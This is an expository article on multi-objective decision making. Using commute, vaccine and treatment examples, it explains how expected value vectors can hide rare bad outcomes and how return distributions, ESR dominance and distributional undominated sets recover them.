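# Why expected value vectors hide rare outcomes in multi-objective decisions, and what return distributions recover

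## Expected value vectors and return distributions

Multi-objective decision making is the study of choices that people judge by several quantities, called objectives, which they keep separate. Objectives might be a medical treatment's benefit and its side effects, or a dam's power output and the flooding downstream. The field draws on decision theory and operations research. For choices made in steps, it also draws on planning and on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error.

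The results of such choices are usually uncertain. People commonly average each objective over all possible outcomes, then compare the options by their averages. This is simple and often right, but it discards information about how often an option goes badly wrong and how severe those failures are.

### A commute as a decision problem

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) includes among its first examples a traveller who wants a trip to be quick, cheap, comfortable and reliable, though these goals conflict. Time and money, with invented numbers, are enough to illustrate expected value vectors and return distributions.

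A commuter walks ten minutes to the station. On nine mornings in ten the train runs, takes 20 minutes and costs €4. On the tenth there is no train. The commuter can then take a taxi, which takes 40 minutes including the wait and costs €34, or stay for the next train, which makes the whole trip 70 minutes at the usual fare. The commuter could instead drive from home, which takes 35 minutes and costs €9 every day.

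The standard model for problems of this kind is the multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP). It consists of:

- a set of states (at home, at the station with a train, at the station without one) and the probabilities of starting in each
- a set of actions (walk, drive, board, take a taxi, wait)
- the probability of each next state, for every state and action (the 0.9 and 0.1 above)
- a reward vector for each step, with one entry per objective
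- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that come later.

Higher rewards are better, so minutes and euros spent are written as negative numbers, and the walk to the station has a reward of (−10, 0). A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "take the train, or a taxi if there is no train".

The return of a policy is the sum of the reward vectors over one run:

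G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A commute is short enough to set γ = 1. Under the taxi policy, an ordinary morning returns (−10, 0) + (−20, −4) = (−30, −4). A morning without a train returns (−10, 0) + (−40, −34) = (−50, −34). The expected value vector is the average return:

V = E[G] = 0.9 × (−30, −4) + 0.1 × (−50, −34) = (−32, −7)

The return distribution lists the two possible outcomes for a morning: (−30, −4) with probability 0.9 and (−50, −34) with probability 0.1. The expected value vector averages these to (−32, −7), although no morning takes 32 minutes and costs €7.

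*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) represents the return as a random vector with one component for each objective. The distribution of a single component is called a marginal distribution. For the taxi policy, one marginal covers travel times of 30 and 50 minutes, and the other covers costs of €4 and €34. The marginals alone do not show whether the slow morning is also the expensive one, so answering that question requires the joint distribution. The joint distribution determines the marginals and the expected value vector, but in general they do not determine the joint distribution.

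### Two policies with the same average

Suppose the first objective is benefit and the second is safety, where 0 means no harm. A steady policy always returns (10, −1). A risky policy returns (10, 0) in 999 runs out of 1,000 and (10, −1000) in the other. Its average on the second objective is

0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × (−1000) = −1

so both policies have the expected value vector (10, −1). A method that works from this vector alone cannot separate them, however clever the rest of it is. One policy does slight harm every time, and the other does none until it causes a disaster.

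Even over 1,000 runs of the risky policy, the average result can be far from the expected −1, because there is a 37% chance of no disaster and a 26% chance of two or more. Someone who runs the policy once will almost certainly get (10, 0), which is better than anything the steady policy can produce. Someone who judges the two policies by a few hundred trials will probably conclude that the risky one is better on safety and equal on benefit.

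### Pareto dominance and why algorithms return a set

Expected values rank all policies when there is one objective, but usually not when there are several, because one policy may be better on time and worse on cost. Pareto dominance can still rank some pairs of policies. A vector V dominates a vector V′ if Vᵢ ≥ V′ᵢ for every objective i and Vᵢ > V′ᵢ for at least one. A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy's expected value vector dominates its own.

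| Policy | Possible returns | Expected value vector |
|---|---|---|
| Train, or taxi if there is no train | (−30, −4) at 90%; (−50, −34) at 10% | (−32, −7) |
| Train, or wait if there is no train | (−30, −4) at 90%; (−70, −4) at 10% | (−34, −4) |
| Drive | (−35, −9) always | (−35, −9) |

Both train policies dominate driving, and neither dominates the other, so the front contains only the two train policies. It excludes driving even though driving is the only option that never takes longer than 35 minutes. A commuter on the way to an exam might well prefer to drive. The vaccine case in the next section covers this kind of loss and a way to compare whole distributions.

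One alternative to computing a front is to ask the commuter what an hour is worth and convert everything to money. Some researchers think a single number is always enough. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known statement of this view in his reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of one scalar reward. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) respond in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* by describing situations where reducing the objectives to one number is impossible or impractical at the time of planning.

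Roijers and colleagues give the example of a public transport system that must balance travel time against pollution. Both can be priced, but the price of pollution credits changes daily, and replanning a complex system every morning may take too long. It is more efficient to compute the best policy for every possible price once, then pick one when the price is known. In another example, a new railway line would speed up travel but spoil a beautiful view. Nobody can put a price on the view, and the members of the committee that must decide disagree about how much it matters. Roijers and colleagues note that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives, so the algorithm should remove only the policies nobody would want and let the people responsible choose among the rest. Hayes and colleagues add in their practical guide that an engineer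 who tunes a single reward by hand is guessing at the preferences of others, such as a government that owns a reservoir.

Saying that nobody would want a dominated policy requires an assumption about preferences, usually the weak one that more of any objective is better, other things being equal. Anyone who meets that condition and decides by averages can safely discard a dominated policy. Deciding by averages matters because, as Röpke and colleagues stress, the Pareto front is based on expected returns and is therefore specific to one decision criterion.

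### Utility before or after the average

A utility function u turns a return vector into one number that expresses how good it is for the decision maker. When returns are uncertain there are two places to put it. Scalarised expected returns (SER) is the criterion that averages first:

SER = u(E[G])

Expected scalarised returns (ESR) is the criterion that applies the utility function to each return and then averages:

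ESR = E[u(G)]

SER suits a policy that someone runs many times when only the accumulated result matters to them, while ESR suits a policy whose every run matters by itself. Hayes's doctoral thesis, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns* (2022), illustrates this with a power plant. If the law limits emissions over a whole year, a clean day can offset a dirty one, so SER fits. If the city fines the plant for each day above a limit, a clean day doesn't cancel the fine for a dirty one, so ESR fits. ESR also fits a patient who will go through a treatment only once.

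Applying the utility function before rather than after taking the expectation can reverse a choice. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021) show this in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* with two lotteries and the utility function u = x₁² + x₂².

| Lottery | Return | Probability | Utility of the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | (4, 3) | 0.5 | 16 + 9 = 25 |
| L₁ | (2, 3) | 0.5 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
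| L₂ | (1, 3) | 0.9 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| L₂ | (10, 2) | 0.1 | 100 + 4 = 104 |

Under SER the averages come first:

E[L₁] = 0.5 × (4, 3) + 0.5 × (2, 3) = (3, 3), with utility 3² + 3² = 18

E[L₂] = 0.9 × (1, 3) + 0.1 × (10, 2) = (1.9, 2.9), with utility 1.9² + 2.9² = 3.61 + 8.41 = 12.02

Under ESR the utilities come first:

L₁: 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 13 = 19

L₂: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 104 = 19.4

So the same person with the same utility function picks L₁ under SER and L₂ under ESR. This happens because the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so for this utility function ESR is SER plus the variances of the two objectives. For L₁, SER is 18 and the variances add up to 1, so ESR is 19. For L₂, SER is 12.02 and the variances add up to 7.38, so ESR is 19.4.

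The rare outcome in L₂ is a good one and supplies 10.4 of the lottery's 19.4 points of expected utility, so ESR favours the gamble here. Any caution under ESR has to come from u. The expected value vector of L₂, (1.9, 2.9), is worse than (3, 3) on both objectives, so L₂ is off the Pareto front. An ESR decision maker who saw only the front would not know that the lottery they prefer exists.

### When the two criteria agree

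For a linear utility function, u(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, the two criteria always give the same number:

E[u(G)] = E[w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ] = w₁E[G₁] + … + wₙE[Gₙ]

= u(E[G])

The first line holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and a constant weight can move outside the average. Neither step works for a square, a product or a threshold. If u bends downwards, so that each further loss lowers u by more than the one before, ESR is at most SER, and spread in the returns lowers ESR. If u bends upwards, as in the lotteries, spread raises ESR.

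With weights w₁ and w₂, the steady and risky policies therefore both score 10w₁ − w₂, under SER and ESR alike. A decision maker with linear preferences is indifferent between a slight harm on every run and a disaster once in a thousand runs, and seeing the full return distribution would not change that. If a decision maker prefers one policy to the other, their preferences are not linear, even if an engineer has modeled them with linear weights.

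When the utility is a product of objectives, ESR needs their joint distribution and not just the marginals, because the average of a product depends on how the objectives vary together. Roijers and colleagues introduce the two criteria with an example in which the utility is the product of two objectives. An agent can go to a state that gives a reward of (1, 1) at each step, or toss a fair coin between a state that gives (3, 0) and one that gives (0, 3). Ignoring a discounting factor common to both options, the coin toss has an average of (1.5, 1.5) and scores 2.25 under SER, against 1 for the sure option. Under ESR it scores 0, because one of the objectives always ends at zero.

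In this example, SER recommends the coin toss even though the decision maker ranks both possible results below (1, 1). This recommendation makes sense if the same person accumulates the results of many runs, because the threes on one objective eventually balance the threes on the other, but it is hard to defend for a single run.

### Older roots of the distinction

Hayes credits Roijers and colleagues with introducing ESR to this field in their survey. They knew of no work on MOMDPs that used it, and they called for some. Averaging utilities over vectors of outcomes is a much older idea, and is the core of multi-attribute utility theory, the branch of decision analysis that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1975 manuscript, *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, and then in the book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The preface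 describes the approach as prescriptive, meaning that it is for people of normal intelligence who want to think systematically about a hard problem, and is neither a description of how they behave nor a theory of ideal reasoners.

Keeney (1976), in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, warned that using the average values of the attributes is "often clearly inappropriate". In his example, one alternative kills half the fish in a stream for certain, and the other has an equal chance of killing all or none of them. The expected loss is 50% in both cases, but Keeney thought most people would prefer the sure loss. He offered this as common sense and cited no survey, and someone who doubts that half a fish population can recover might prefer the gamble. A utility function over outcomes can represent either preference, but the averages can't, because they are the same for both alternatives.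 Keeney justifies maximising expected utility with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice. Anyone who accepts these axioms should choose the alternative with the highest expected utility.

So decision analysts defaulted to something like ESR, while researchers in multi-objective planning and learning mostly worked with SER. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) still describe SER as perhaps the most prevalent way to consider utility. They also argue that one problem can call for utility at several timescales, as discussed later in the toxic exposure case.

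### How much a rare disaster weighs

ESR requires the utility of every possible return, which is a problem when the utility function is still unknown at planning time. Hayes and colleagues illustrate this with a lottery that pays (−20, 1) or (20, 3) with equal probability, for an average of (0, 2). If an algorithm stores only that average, it loses the −20, and nobody can later judge how bad that outcome would be. They propose keeping the return distribution until the decision maker's preferences become clear, then computing the expected utility.

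Keeping the distribution does not by itself make anyone take the tail seriously. ESR is an average too, and a rare outcome enters it with its small probability attached. How much it counts depends entirely on the utility function. Three functions give three verdicts on the steady and the risky policy, where x₁ is benefit and x₂ is safety:

| Utility function | Treatment of harm | ESR, steady | ESR, risky |
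|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | in proportion to its size | 9 | 9 |
| x₁ − x₂² | by the square of its size | 9 | −990 |
| x₁ + max(x₂, −10) | in proportion up to 10, then no further | 9 | 9.99 |

Both policies have an SER score of 9 in all three rows. Their ESR scores differ in two rows, each favoring a different policy. The last function would suit a company that goes bankrupt at a loss of 10, leaving others to bear the remaining 990. The risky policy is better for that company and has the higher ESR score.

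If utility is benefit minus a penalty h for harm, with no penalty for no harm, the steady policy incurs a penalty of h(1) on every run, and the risky one incurs h(1000) on one run in a thousand. Under ESR, the steady policy is better exactly when h(1000) is more than 1,000 times h(1). Someone who considers the disaster 500 times as bad as the slight harm would still get the risky policy.

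## Five vaccines: a safer option that the averages rule out

A traveller must take one of five vaccines to enter a country. Hayes and colleagues invented this case for their paper on ESR dominance, a way to compare whole return distributions. Each vaccine has several possible outcomes, each scored from 0 (worst) to 5 (best) on safety and on effectiveness. A low safety score means severe side effects, and a high effectiveness score means the vaccine gives immunity. The traveller will be vaccinated only once, so ESR is the appropriate criterion.

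| Vaccine | Possible returns (safety, effectiveness) | Expected value vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) at 5%; (2, 1) at 5%; (3, 2) at 10%; (4, 2) at 80% | (3.7, 1.85) |
| 2 | (0, 0) at 10%; (1, 1) at 10%; (2, 0) at 50%; (2, 1) at 30% | (1.7, 0.4) |
| 3 | (1, 0) at 10%; (1, 3) at 10%; (3, 4) at 20%; (5, 4) at 60% | (3.8, 3.5) |
| 4 | (1, 0) at 10%; (2, 1) at 40%; (3, 1) at 40%; (3, 2) at 10% | (2.4, 1.0) |
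| 5 | (0, 0) at 80%; (1, 1) at 5%; (1, 2) at 5%; (4, 0) at 10% | (0.5, 0.15) |

Vaccine 3 has the best average on both objectives, so it is the only one on the Pareto front. A program that works from averages would offer the traveller only this vaccine.

But vaccine 3 has a 20% chance of a safety score of 1, while vaccine 1 never scores below 2. Vaccine 3 has the higher average safety only because it scores 5 in 60% of cases and vaccine 1 never scores above 4. In half of the cases where vaccine 3 scores 1 for safety, its effectiveness is also 0, so the traveller suffers the side effects and gets no protection.

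### Who would want vaccine 1

Suppose the traveller's utility is the effectiveness score, minus a penalty c if safety is 1 or less. Vaccine 1 never incurs the penalty and vaccine 3 incurs it in one case in five, so under ESR:

Vaccine 1: 1.85

Vaccine 3: 3.5 − 0.2c

Vaccine 1 is better when 0.2c > 1.65, or c > 8.25. The other three vaccines score below vaccine 1 at every penalty.

A penalty of 8.25 is more than twice the gap between the best and worst effectiveness in the table, so the traveller has to care a lot about avoiding a bad reaction. Someone with a history of severe reactions might, but a healthy person on the way to an outbreak probably wouldn't. Many other utility functions favour vaccine 3. If utility is safety times effectiveness, for instance, vaccine 3 scores 14.7 and vaccine 1 scores 7.1. The argument for keeping vaccine 1 is only that some reasonable people would choose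 it.

SER gives these people the wrong answer however large their penalty c is. Both vaccines have an average safety far above 1, so the penalty never applies, and vaccine 3 scores 3.5 while the other scores 1.85.

### First-order stochastic dominance

If the program knew c, it could choose the vaccine with the highest expected utility. Without c, it needs a rule for discarding bad vaccines that holds for every plausible utility function. Economists have long used stochastic dominance for this.

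With one objective, the cumulative distribution function (CDF) F(z) is the probability of a score of z or less. A distribution F first-order stochastically dominates a distribution G if F(z) ≤ G(z) for every z. Low scores are then never more likely under F, wherever one draws the line between low and high. These are the CDFs for the safety of three of the vaccines:

| Probability of a safety score of at most | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
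|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Vaccine 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Vaccine 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On safety alone, vaccine 1 dominates vaccine 4. Neither vaccine 1 nor vaccine 3 dominates the other, because vaccine 1 has the lower CDF at the values 1, 2 and 3, while vaccine 3 has the lower CDF at 4.

Dominance is useful because it guarantees at least as high an expected utility for everyone who prefers higher scores. The proof is short when there are finitely many scores x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. Think of them as a staircase. Every outcome is worth at least u(x₁), and an outcome above xᵢ also earns the step u(xᵢ₊₁) − u(xᵢ). The probability of getting above xᵢ is 1 − F(xᵢ), so

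E[u] under F = u(x₁) + Σ (1 − F(xᵢ)) × (u(xᵢ₊₁) − u(xᵢ))

where i runs from 1 to n − 1. Subtracting the same expression for G leaves

E[u] under F − E[u] under G = Σ (G(xᵢ) − F(xᵢ)) × (u(xᵢ₊₁) − u(xᵢ))

If F dominates G, the first factor is never negative. If u is increasing, neither is the second. So the sum can't be negative, which completes the proof.

Courtault, Crettez and Hayek (2006), in *Characterization of Stochastic Dominance for Discrete Random Variables*, derive this formula by summation by parts and also prove the converse. If F(xⱼ) exceeds G(xⱼ) for some j, take a utility function that is flat except for a step up between xⱼ and xⱼ₊₁. Only one term of the sum remains, and it is negative. So first-order dominance holds exactly when everyone who prefers higher scores agrees that F is at least as good as G. MIT's *Stochastic Dominance*, lecture notes from 2010, adds that one can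 turn the dominated distribution into the dominating one by moving probability from worse results to better ones.

The formula also explains how vaccine 3 gets its higher average safety. For any utility that depends on safety alone, vaccine 1's advantage over vaccine 3 is

0.2 × (u(2) − u(1)) + 0.1 × (u(3) − u(2)) + 0.2 × (u(4) − u(3)) − 0.6 × (u(5) − u(4))

If every step is worth one point, the total is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which is the gap between the averages of 3.7 and 3.8. Vaccine 3's lead comes entirely from the step between 4 and 5. A traveller who thinks 4 is already fine and cares only about the lower steps would call vaccine 1 safer.

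Averaging treats all the steps on a rating scale as equal, which is a strong assumption. If the best safety rating counted as 4.8 instead of 5, vaccine 3's average safety would be 3.68 and vaccine 1 would be back on the Pareto front. The comparison of CDFs would not change, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Assuming that the traveller is risk-averse doesn't help. Courtault and colleagues and the MIT notes also cover second-order stochastic dominance, which requires agreement only among people for whom each step up is worth no more than the one before. The test for whether vaccine 1 dominates vaccine 3 subtracts vaccine 1's CDF from vaccine 3's and adds up the differences from the lowest score. Vaccine 1 fails if any running total is negative, and the totals are 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and −0.1. The last total always equals the difference between the averages, so an option with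 a lower average can never pass, however safe its tail is. Vaccine 3 fails the reverse test at a score of 1. Risk-averse travellers can therefore disagree about which of the two is safer, depending on how risk-averse they are.

### ESR dominance and the ESR set

With two objectives, F(v) is the probability that safety is at most v₁ and effectiveness is at most v₂. Hayes and colleagues say that X ESR-dominates Y if

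F_X(v) ≤ F_Y(v) for every v, and F_X(v) < F_Y(v) for at least one v

Without the strict part, two options with identical distributions would dominate each other. The ESR set contains every option that no other option ESR-dominates.

As Röpke and colleagues point out, the CDF of a discrete distribution changes only in steps, so a computer needs to check only finitely many points. By hand, two points are enough to show that vaccines 1 and 3 both belong to the ESR set:

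| Probability of | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 3 | Vaccine 4 | Vaccine 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety at most 1 and effectiveness at most 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Safety at most 3 and effectiveness at most 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Another vaccine can dominate vaccine 1 only if its CDF is no higher than vaccine 1's everywhere. In the first row, the other four vaccines all have higher values than vaccine 1, so none of them dominates it. The second row rules out dominance over vaccine 3 in the same way.

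Vaccine 1 dominates vaccines 2, 4 and 5, as we can show by moving probability upwards, as in the MIT notes. To turn vaccine 4 into vaccine 1, we split the 10% at (1, 0) equally between (2, 0) and (2, 1), and move the total of 80% originally at (2, 1) and (3, 1) to (4, 2). The 10% at (3, 2) stays where it is. None of these moves makes an outcome worse on either objective. Similar moves turn vaccines 2 and 5 into vaccine 1.

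With two objectives, a lower CDF guarantees a higher expected utility only if the utility function meets an extra condition, which the next section explains. The argument from moving probability doesn't need that condition, so anyone who prefers higher scores can restrict the choice in this table to vaccines 1 and 3.

Comparing averages also rules out vaccine 4 because vaccine 3 is better on average, but this reason is questionable. Vaccine 3 is twice as likely as vaccine 4 to have a safety score of 1, and it doesn't ESR-dominate vaccine 4. Only vaccine 1 does, so if vaccine 1 were out of stock, vaccine 4 would join the ESR set, and a traveller with a penalty above 25 would prefer it to vaccine 3.

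Hayes and colleagues also define ESR dominance by the probability of beating each vector v, and treat the two definitions as interchangeable. They are interchangeable with one objective, because the probability of beating z is 1 − F(z), but they can disagree with two. For example, a fair coin toss between (0, 1) and (1, 0) has a lower CDF than one between (0, 0) and (1, 1), because it never scores 0 on both objectives. But only the second toss can score 1 on both, so the first doesn't dominate it under the probability definition. For the vaccines, both definitions give the same set.

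### Learning the set from trials

So far the probabilities were known. Hayes and colleagues also wrote an algorithm called multi-objective tabular distributional reinforcement learning (MOTDRL) for when they are unknown. It handles multi-armed bandits, problems where a program repeatedly picks one of several options and sees a result, with no further steps. In his thesis, Hayes describes it as the first algorithm that can learn the ESR set for such problems.

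MOTDRL keeps a table of counts for each vaccine, with one axis for safety and one for effectiveness. It works as follows:

1. Try every vaccine a few times (five in the experiments) and count how often each pair of scores comes up.
2. Divide the counts by the number of trials to estimate the probabilities, and add these up to get the CDF.
3. Adjust each vaccine's estimated distribution by an exploration bonus, then find the vaccines that no other vaccine ESR-dominates.
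4. Pick one of these at random, try it, add the result to its table and return to step 2.

The bonus for vaccine i is

√( 2 ln( n × (D × |E\*|)^(1/4) ) / Nᵢ )

where n is the total number of trials, Nᵢ the number for this vaccine, D the number of objectives and |E\*| the size of the true ESR set. It is about 1.2 after the first 25 trials. For a vaccine that has had 1,000 out of 100,000 trials it is about 0.15. Its purpose is to keep the program from giving up on a vaccine after too few trials. Hayes and colleagues describe adding it to the estimated probabilities, which is hard to take literally, because higher probabilities mean a higher CDF and would make a neglected vaccine look worse. Presumably the bonus should shift the returns themselves.

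Exploration matters because a few trials can easily miss rare outcomes. Five trials of vaccine 3 have a 33% chance of including no safety score of 1, which would make the vaccine look better than it is. That error tends to correct itself, because a vaccine that looks good stays in the set and the program keeps trying it. An unlucky start for a good vaccine is harder to correct, because the vaccine can drop out of the set and then depends on the bonus to get back in.

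Hayes and colleagues ran MOTDRL on the vaccine table 10 times, with 200,000 simulated vaccinations, or episodes, per run. They measured success with an F1 score, which combines the share of the learned set that is correct with the share of the true set that MOTDRL has found. A learned distribution counted as correct if its CDF was within 0.01 of the true one everywhere. The score reached its maximum of 1 after about 120,000 episodes, so MOTDRL had recovered both vaccines and their distributions by then.

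Much of that effort goes into making the estimates precise. At the point where vaccine 3's CDF is 0.4, it takes about 9,600 trials of that vaccine to bring two standard errors down to 0.01. A traveller who only wants to know which vaccines to consider could manage with a rougher estimate. Still, the algorithm here uses a very large number of vaccinations to inform a choice that one person makes once, and some of those vaccinations use vaccines that are worse for everybody. That matters little in a simulation, but it would be a serious objection to running the algorithm on patients.

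In a second test, with five unnamed options, the Pareto front again had one member and the ESR set had two. MOTDRL found both, after about 100,000 episodes according to the paper and 150,000 according to Hayes's thesis.

Hayes and colleagues chose the numbers in both tests, so the results don't show how often real decisions look like this. The experiments also left out the step where a person chooses between the two distributions. And a 20% chance is not very rare. If a vaccine had a disastrous side effect in one case in 1,000, the five initial trials would miss it 99.5% of the time.

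### What the algorithm has to know in advance

Hayes states in his thesis that the program is given the range of possible returns and the size of the ESR set before it starts. The program is trying to find that set, but being given its size makes little difference. The size appears only in the bonus, under a fourth root and inside a logarithm. Replacing the true size of 2 with 5, the number of vaccines, makes the bonus about 3% larger at the start and less than 1% larger by the end. The F1 score is more of a problem because computing it requires the true set itself. Hayes acknowledges that the score can therefore be used only on problems whose answer is already known.

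The range is a bigger limitation for anyone worried about rare disasters. The count table needs a cell for every possible return, so someone has to choose the worst return it covers in advance, and any outcome below that has no cell. The tables also grow quickly with the number of objectives. Hayes and colleagues set the range to 0–10, which gives 121 cells per vaccine for two objectives. Six objectives at the same range would need about 1.8 million. Hayes's thesis extends the general approach to sequences of decisions with a different algorithm, discussed in the Space Traders case.

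Some newer work on bandits still compares options by their averages. *Stochastic Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) defines dominance by expected rewards, then narrows the Pareto front to the options that give the best cumulative performance over repeated choices. That makes sense for a health service that cares only about its totals over many patients. *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier* (2026) studies how to find the best options with a chosen level of confidence, and also represents each option by its mean vector. Vaccine 1 loses to vaccine 3 under either approach, and collecting more data would only make the program more confident in dropping it.

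## Two treatments: which options a decision maker should be shown

A patient and a doctor have to choose between two treatments. They care about efficacy (v₁) and comfort (v₂), and the patient wants a balance between the two, which the utility function u = v₁ × v₂ represents. Treatment A returns (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, so it either works but has bad side effects or is comfortable but doesn't work. Treatment B always returns (0.45, 0.45). Röpke and colleagues use this example to motivate their alternatives to the Pareto front.

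A's expected value vector, (0.5, 0.5), Pareto dominates B's, so a doctor who compared only averages would not mention B. But both of A's outcomes have a utility of 0, while B's utility is 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. The patient will most likely go through the treatment only once, so ESR applies and B is the better choice.

With two treatments, the doctor can describe both. Deciding what to show is harder when a program has found thousands of policies and nobody knows u yet. The program has to make the list short enough to use without discarding the best policy for this patient. The ESR set from the vaccine case is one possible shortlist, and Röpke and colleagues propose two more.

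### Distributional dominance

Röpke and colleagues say that X distributionally dominates Y if two conditions hold:

- F_X(v) ≤ F_Y(v) for every v, where F is the joint CDF
- on at least one objective, the CDF of X's marginal distribution is nowhere above Y's and somewhere below it.

The distributional undominated set (DUS) contains every policy that no other policy distributionally dominates. Treatment B belongs to it because treatment A fails the first condition for dominating B. The probability that efficacy is at most 0 and comfort at most 1 is 0.5 under A but 0 under B.

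ESR dominance has the same first condition but requires only that the joint CDF be lower somewhere. For example, suppose X returns (2, 4) with probability 2/3 and (4, 2) with probability 1/3, while Y returns (2, 2), (2, 4) or (4, 4) with probability 1/3 each. X and Y have the same marginal distributions and differ only in how the scores are paired. X's joint CDF is lower at (2, 2) and equal at the other three combinations of scores, so X ESR-dominates Y. Yet someone with the utility function v₁ + v₂ gets an average of 6 from each and has no reason to discard Y.

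X and Y also have the same expected value vector, so if there are no other options, both are on the Pareto front, but the ESR set leaves one of them out. The condition on the marginals prevents this in the DUS. A lower marginal CDF means a higher average on that objective, so distributional dominance always implies Pareto dominance of the averages. The DUS therefore contains the whole Pareto front, and a decision maker who uses SER can start from it without missing any option on the front.

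Röpke and colleagues prove two theorems about expected utility:

1. If X has a higher expected utility than Y for every strictly increasing utility function, then X distributionally dominates Y. So the DUS never keeps a policy that everyone would rank below the same rival.
2. With two objectives, if X distributionally dominates Y, then X has a higher expected utility for every strictly increasing utility function whose cross-derivative ∂²u/∂v₁∂v₂ is never positive.

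The second theorem is the guarantee that the program hasn't thrown away something the patient wants. It covers only some patients.

### Mixtures and the convex set

Three policies from the appendix of Röpke and colleagues, here called P, Q and R, show why one might prune the DUS further. P always returns (1, 5), Q always returns (5, 1), and R returns (1, 3) or (3, 1) with equal probability. Neither P nor Q dominates R, so all three are in the DUS. But choosing between P and Q with a fair coin toss returns (1, 5) or (5, 1) with equal probability, which distributionally dominates R.

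Patients don't have to toss the coin, because under ESR the expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts. If the mixture is better than R for some patient, then P or Q must be better than R for that patient. Patients may disagree about P and Q, but no patient covered by the guarantee needs R. The convex distributional undominated set (CDUS) leaves out every policy that some mixture distributionally dominates.

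R is on the Pareto front, with an average of (2, 2), so the CDUS can leave out policies that are on the front. This matters to someone who decides by averages. If their utility is the lower of the two averages, R scores 2, while P and Q each score 1. They could do better by alternating between P and Q, which averages (3, 3), but not everyone can alternate.

The CDUS can also contain policies off the front. Suppose one policy always returns (2, 5), and another returns (1, 5) or (3, 3) with equal probability. The second has the worse average, (2, 4), but only it can reach 3 on the first objective, so it stays in the CDUS.

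The remaining set is the convex hull, which contains the policies that are best for some linear utility function.

| Set | What removes a policy | Whom the set suits |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | A mixture with a better expected value vector | People with linear utility |
| Pareto front | A policy with a better expected value vector | People who use SER |
| CDUS | A mixture that distributionally dominates it | People who use ESR and whom the guarantee covers |
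| DUS | A policy that distributionally dominates it | Both of these groups |

The convex hull lies inside the Pareto front and inside the CDUS, and both of these lie inside the DUS.

Finding the CDUS requires checking each policy against infinitely many possible mixtures. Röpke and colleagues turn each check into a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely. To check R, the algorithm looks for non-negative weights on the other policies that add up to 1. At every point where a CDF steps, the weighted sum of the other policies' CDFs must be no higher than R's. Among the weights that satisfy this, the algorithm maximises the total amount by which the mixture's marginal CDFs lie below R's. If the maximum is above 0, it removes R.

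In the example, the mixture's CDF at (1, 5) equals the weight on P, and R's CDF there is 0.5, so the weight on P can be at most 0.5. The same argument at (5, 1) limits the weight on Q to 0.5, so only an even mixture passes. On each objective, that mixture has a 50% chance of scoring 3 or less, while R is certain to do so. The maximum is therefore positive, and R is removed.

The programme needs the joint CDFs. For cases where only the marginals are available, Röpke and colleagues also give a version that multiplies them as if the objectives were independent. For treatment A, this would assign a 25% chance to (1, 1), which never occurs. The linked rewards case covers learning the joint distribution instead.

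### Learning the set with DIMOQ

Röpke and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, distributional multi-objective Q-learning (DIMOQ), to find the DUS in a sequential problem. It extends Pareto Q-learning, an algorithm from 2014 that learns the Pareto front. For every state and action, DIMOQ keeps a set of return distributions, one for each promising way to continue. It works as follows:

1. Take random walks through the problem to estimate the probability of each next state, then fix these estimates. If they kept shifting, the algorithm would fill its sets with slightly different copies of the same distribution.
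2. Run training episodes, usually choosing the action whose set looks best and sometimes a random one. Record the rewards that follow.
3. At the next state, pool the distributions for all actions and drop the distributionally dominated ones.
4. Discount each remaining distribution and add the reward distribution for the step just taken.
5. If an action can lead to several next states, pick one distribution for each of them and mix these by the probabilities of the states. Do this for every combination.

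The last step makes the sets grow quickly. Two possible next states with 20 distributions each give 400 combinations, and the number multiplies again at every earlier step. Röpke and colleagues therefore rounded the distributions to three decimals and merged similar ones whenever a set passed a limit of 10, 15 or 20 distributions, depending on the size of the problem.

The tests of DIMOQ used randomly generated MOMDPs with two objectives, in three sizes. There were five random seeds for each size, and each run used 50,000 random walks and 2,000 training episodes.

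| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Actions | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Maximum steps | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Mean run time | 1 min 21 s | 1 h 49 min | 17 h 1 min |
| Mean number of policies in the DUS | 13 | 372 | 639 |
| Share of these in the CDUS | 96% | 61% | 53% |
| Share on the Pareto front | 40% | 6.3% | 3.4% |
| Share in the convex hull | 36% | 2.9% | 1.3% |

Even the large problems are tiny by reinforcement learning standards, yet they took 10 to 28 hours on one processor core. Röpke and colleagues acknowledge that DIMOQ scales badly and suggest function approximation as a remedy. The Fishwood case covers sets learned by neural networks.

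The merging makes the sets approximate, and the exact ones are probably larger. It is also hard to know how far the percentages apply to real decisions, which have more structure than random MOMDPs. The CDUS contained the whole Pareto front in all of these runs, though this isn't true in general.

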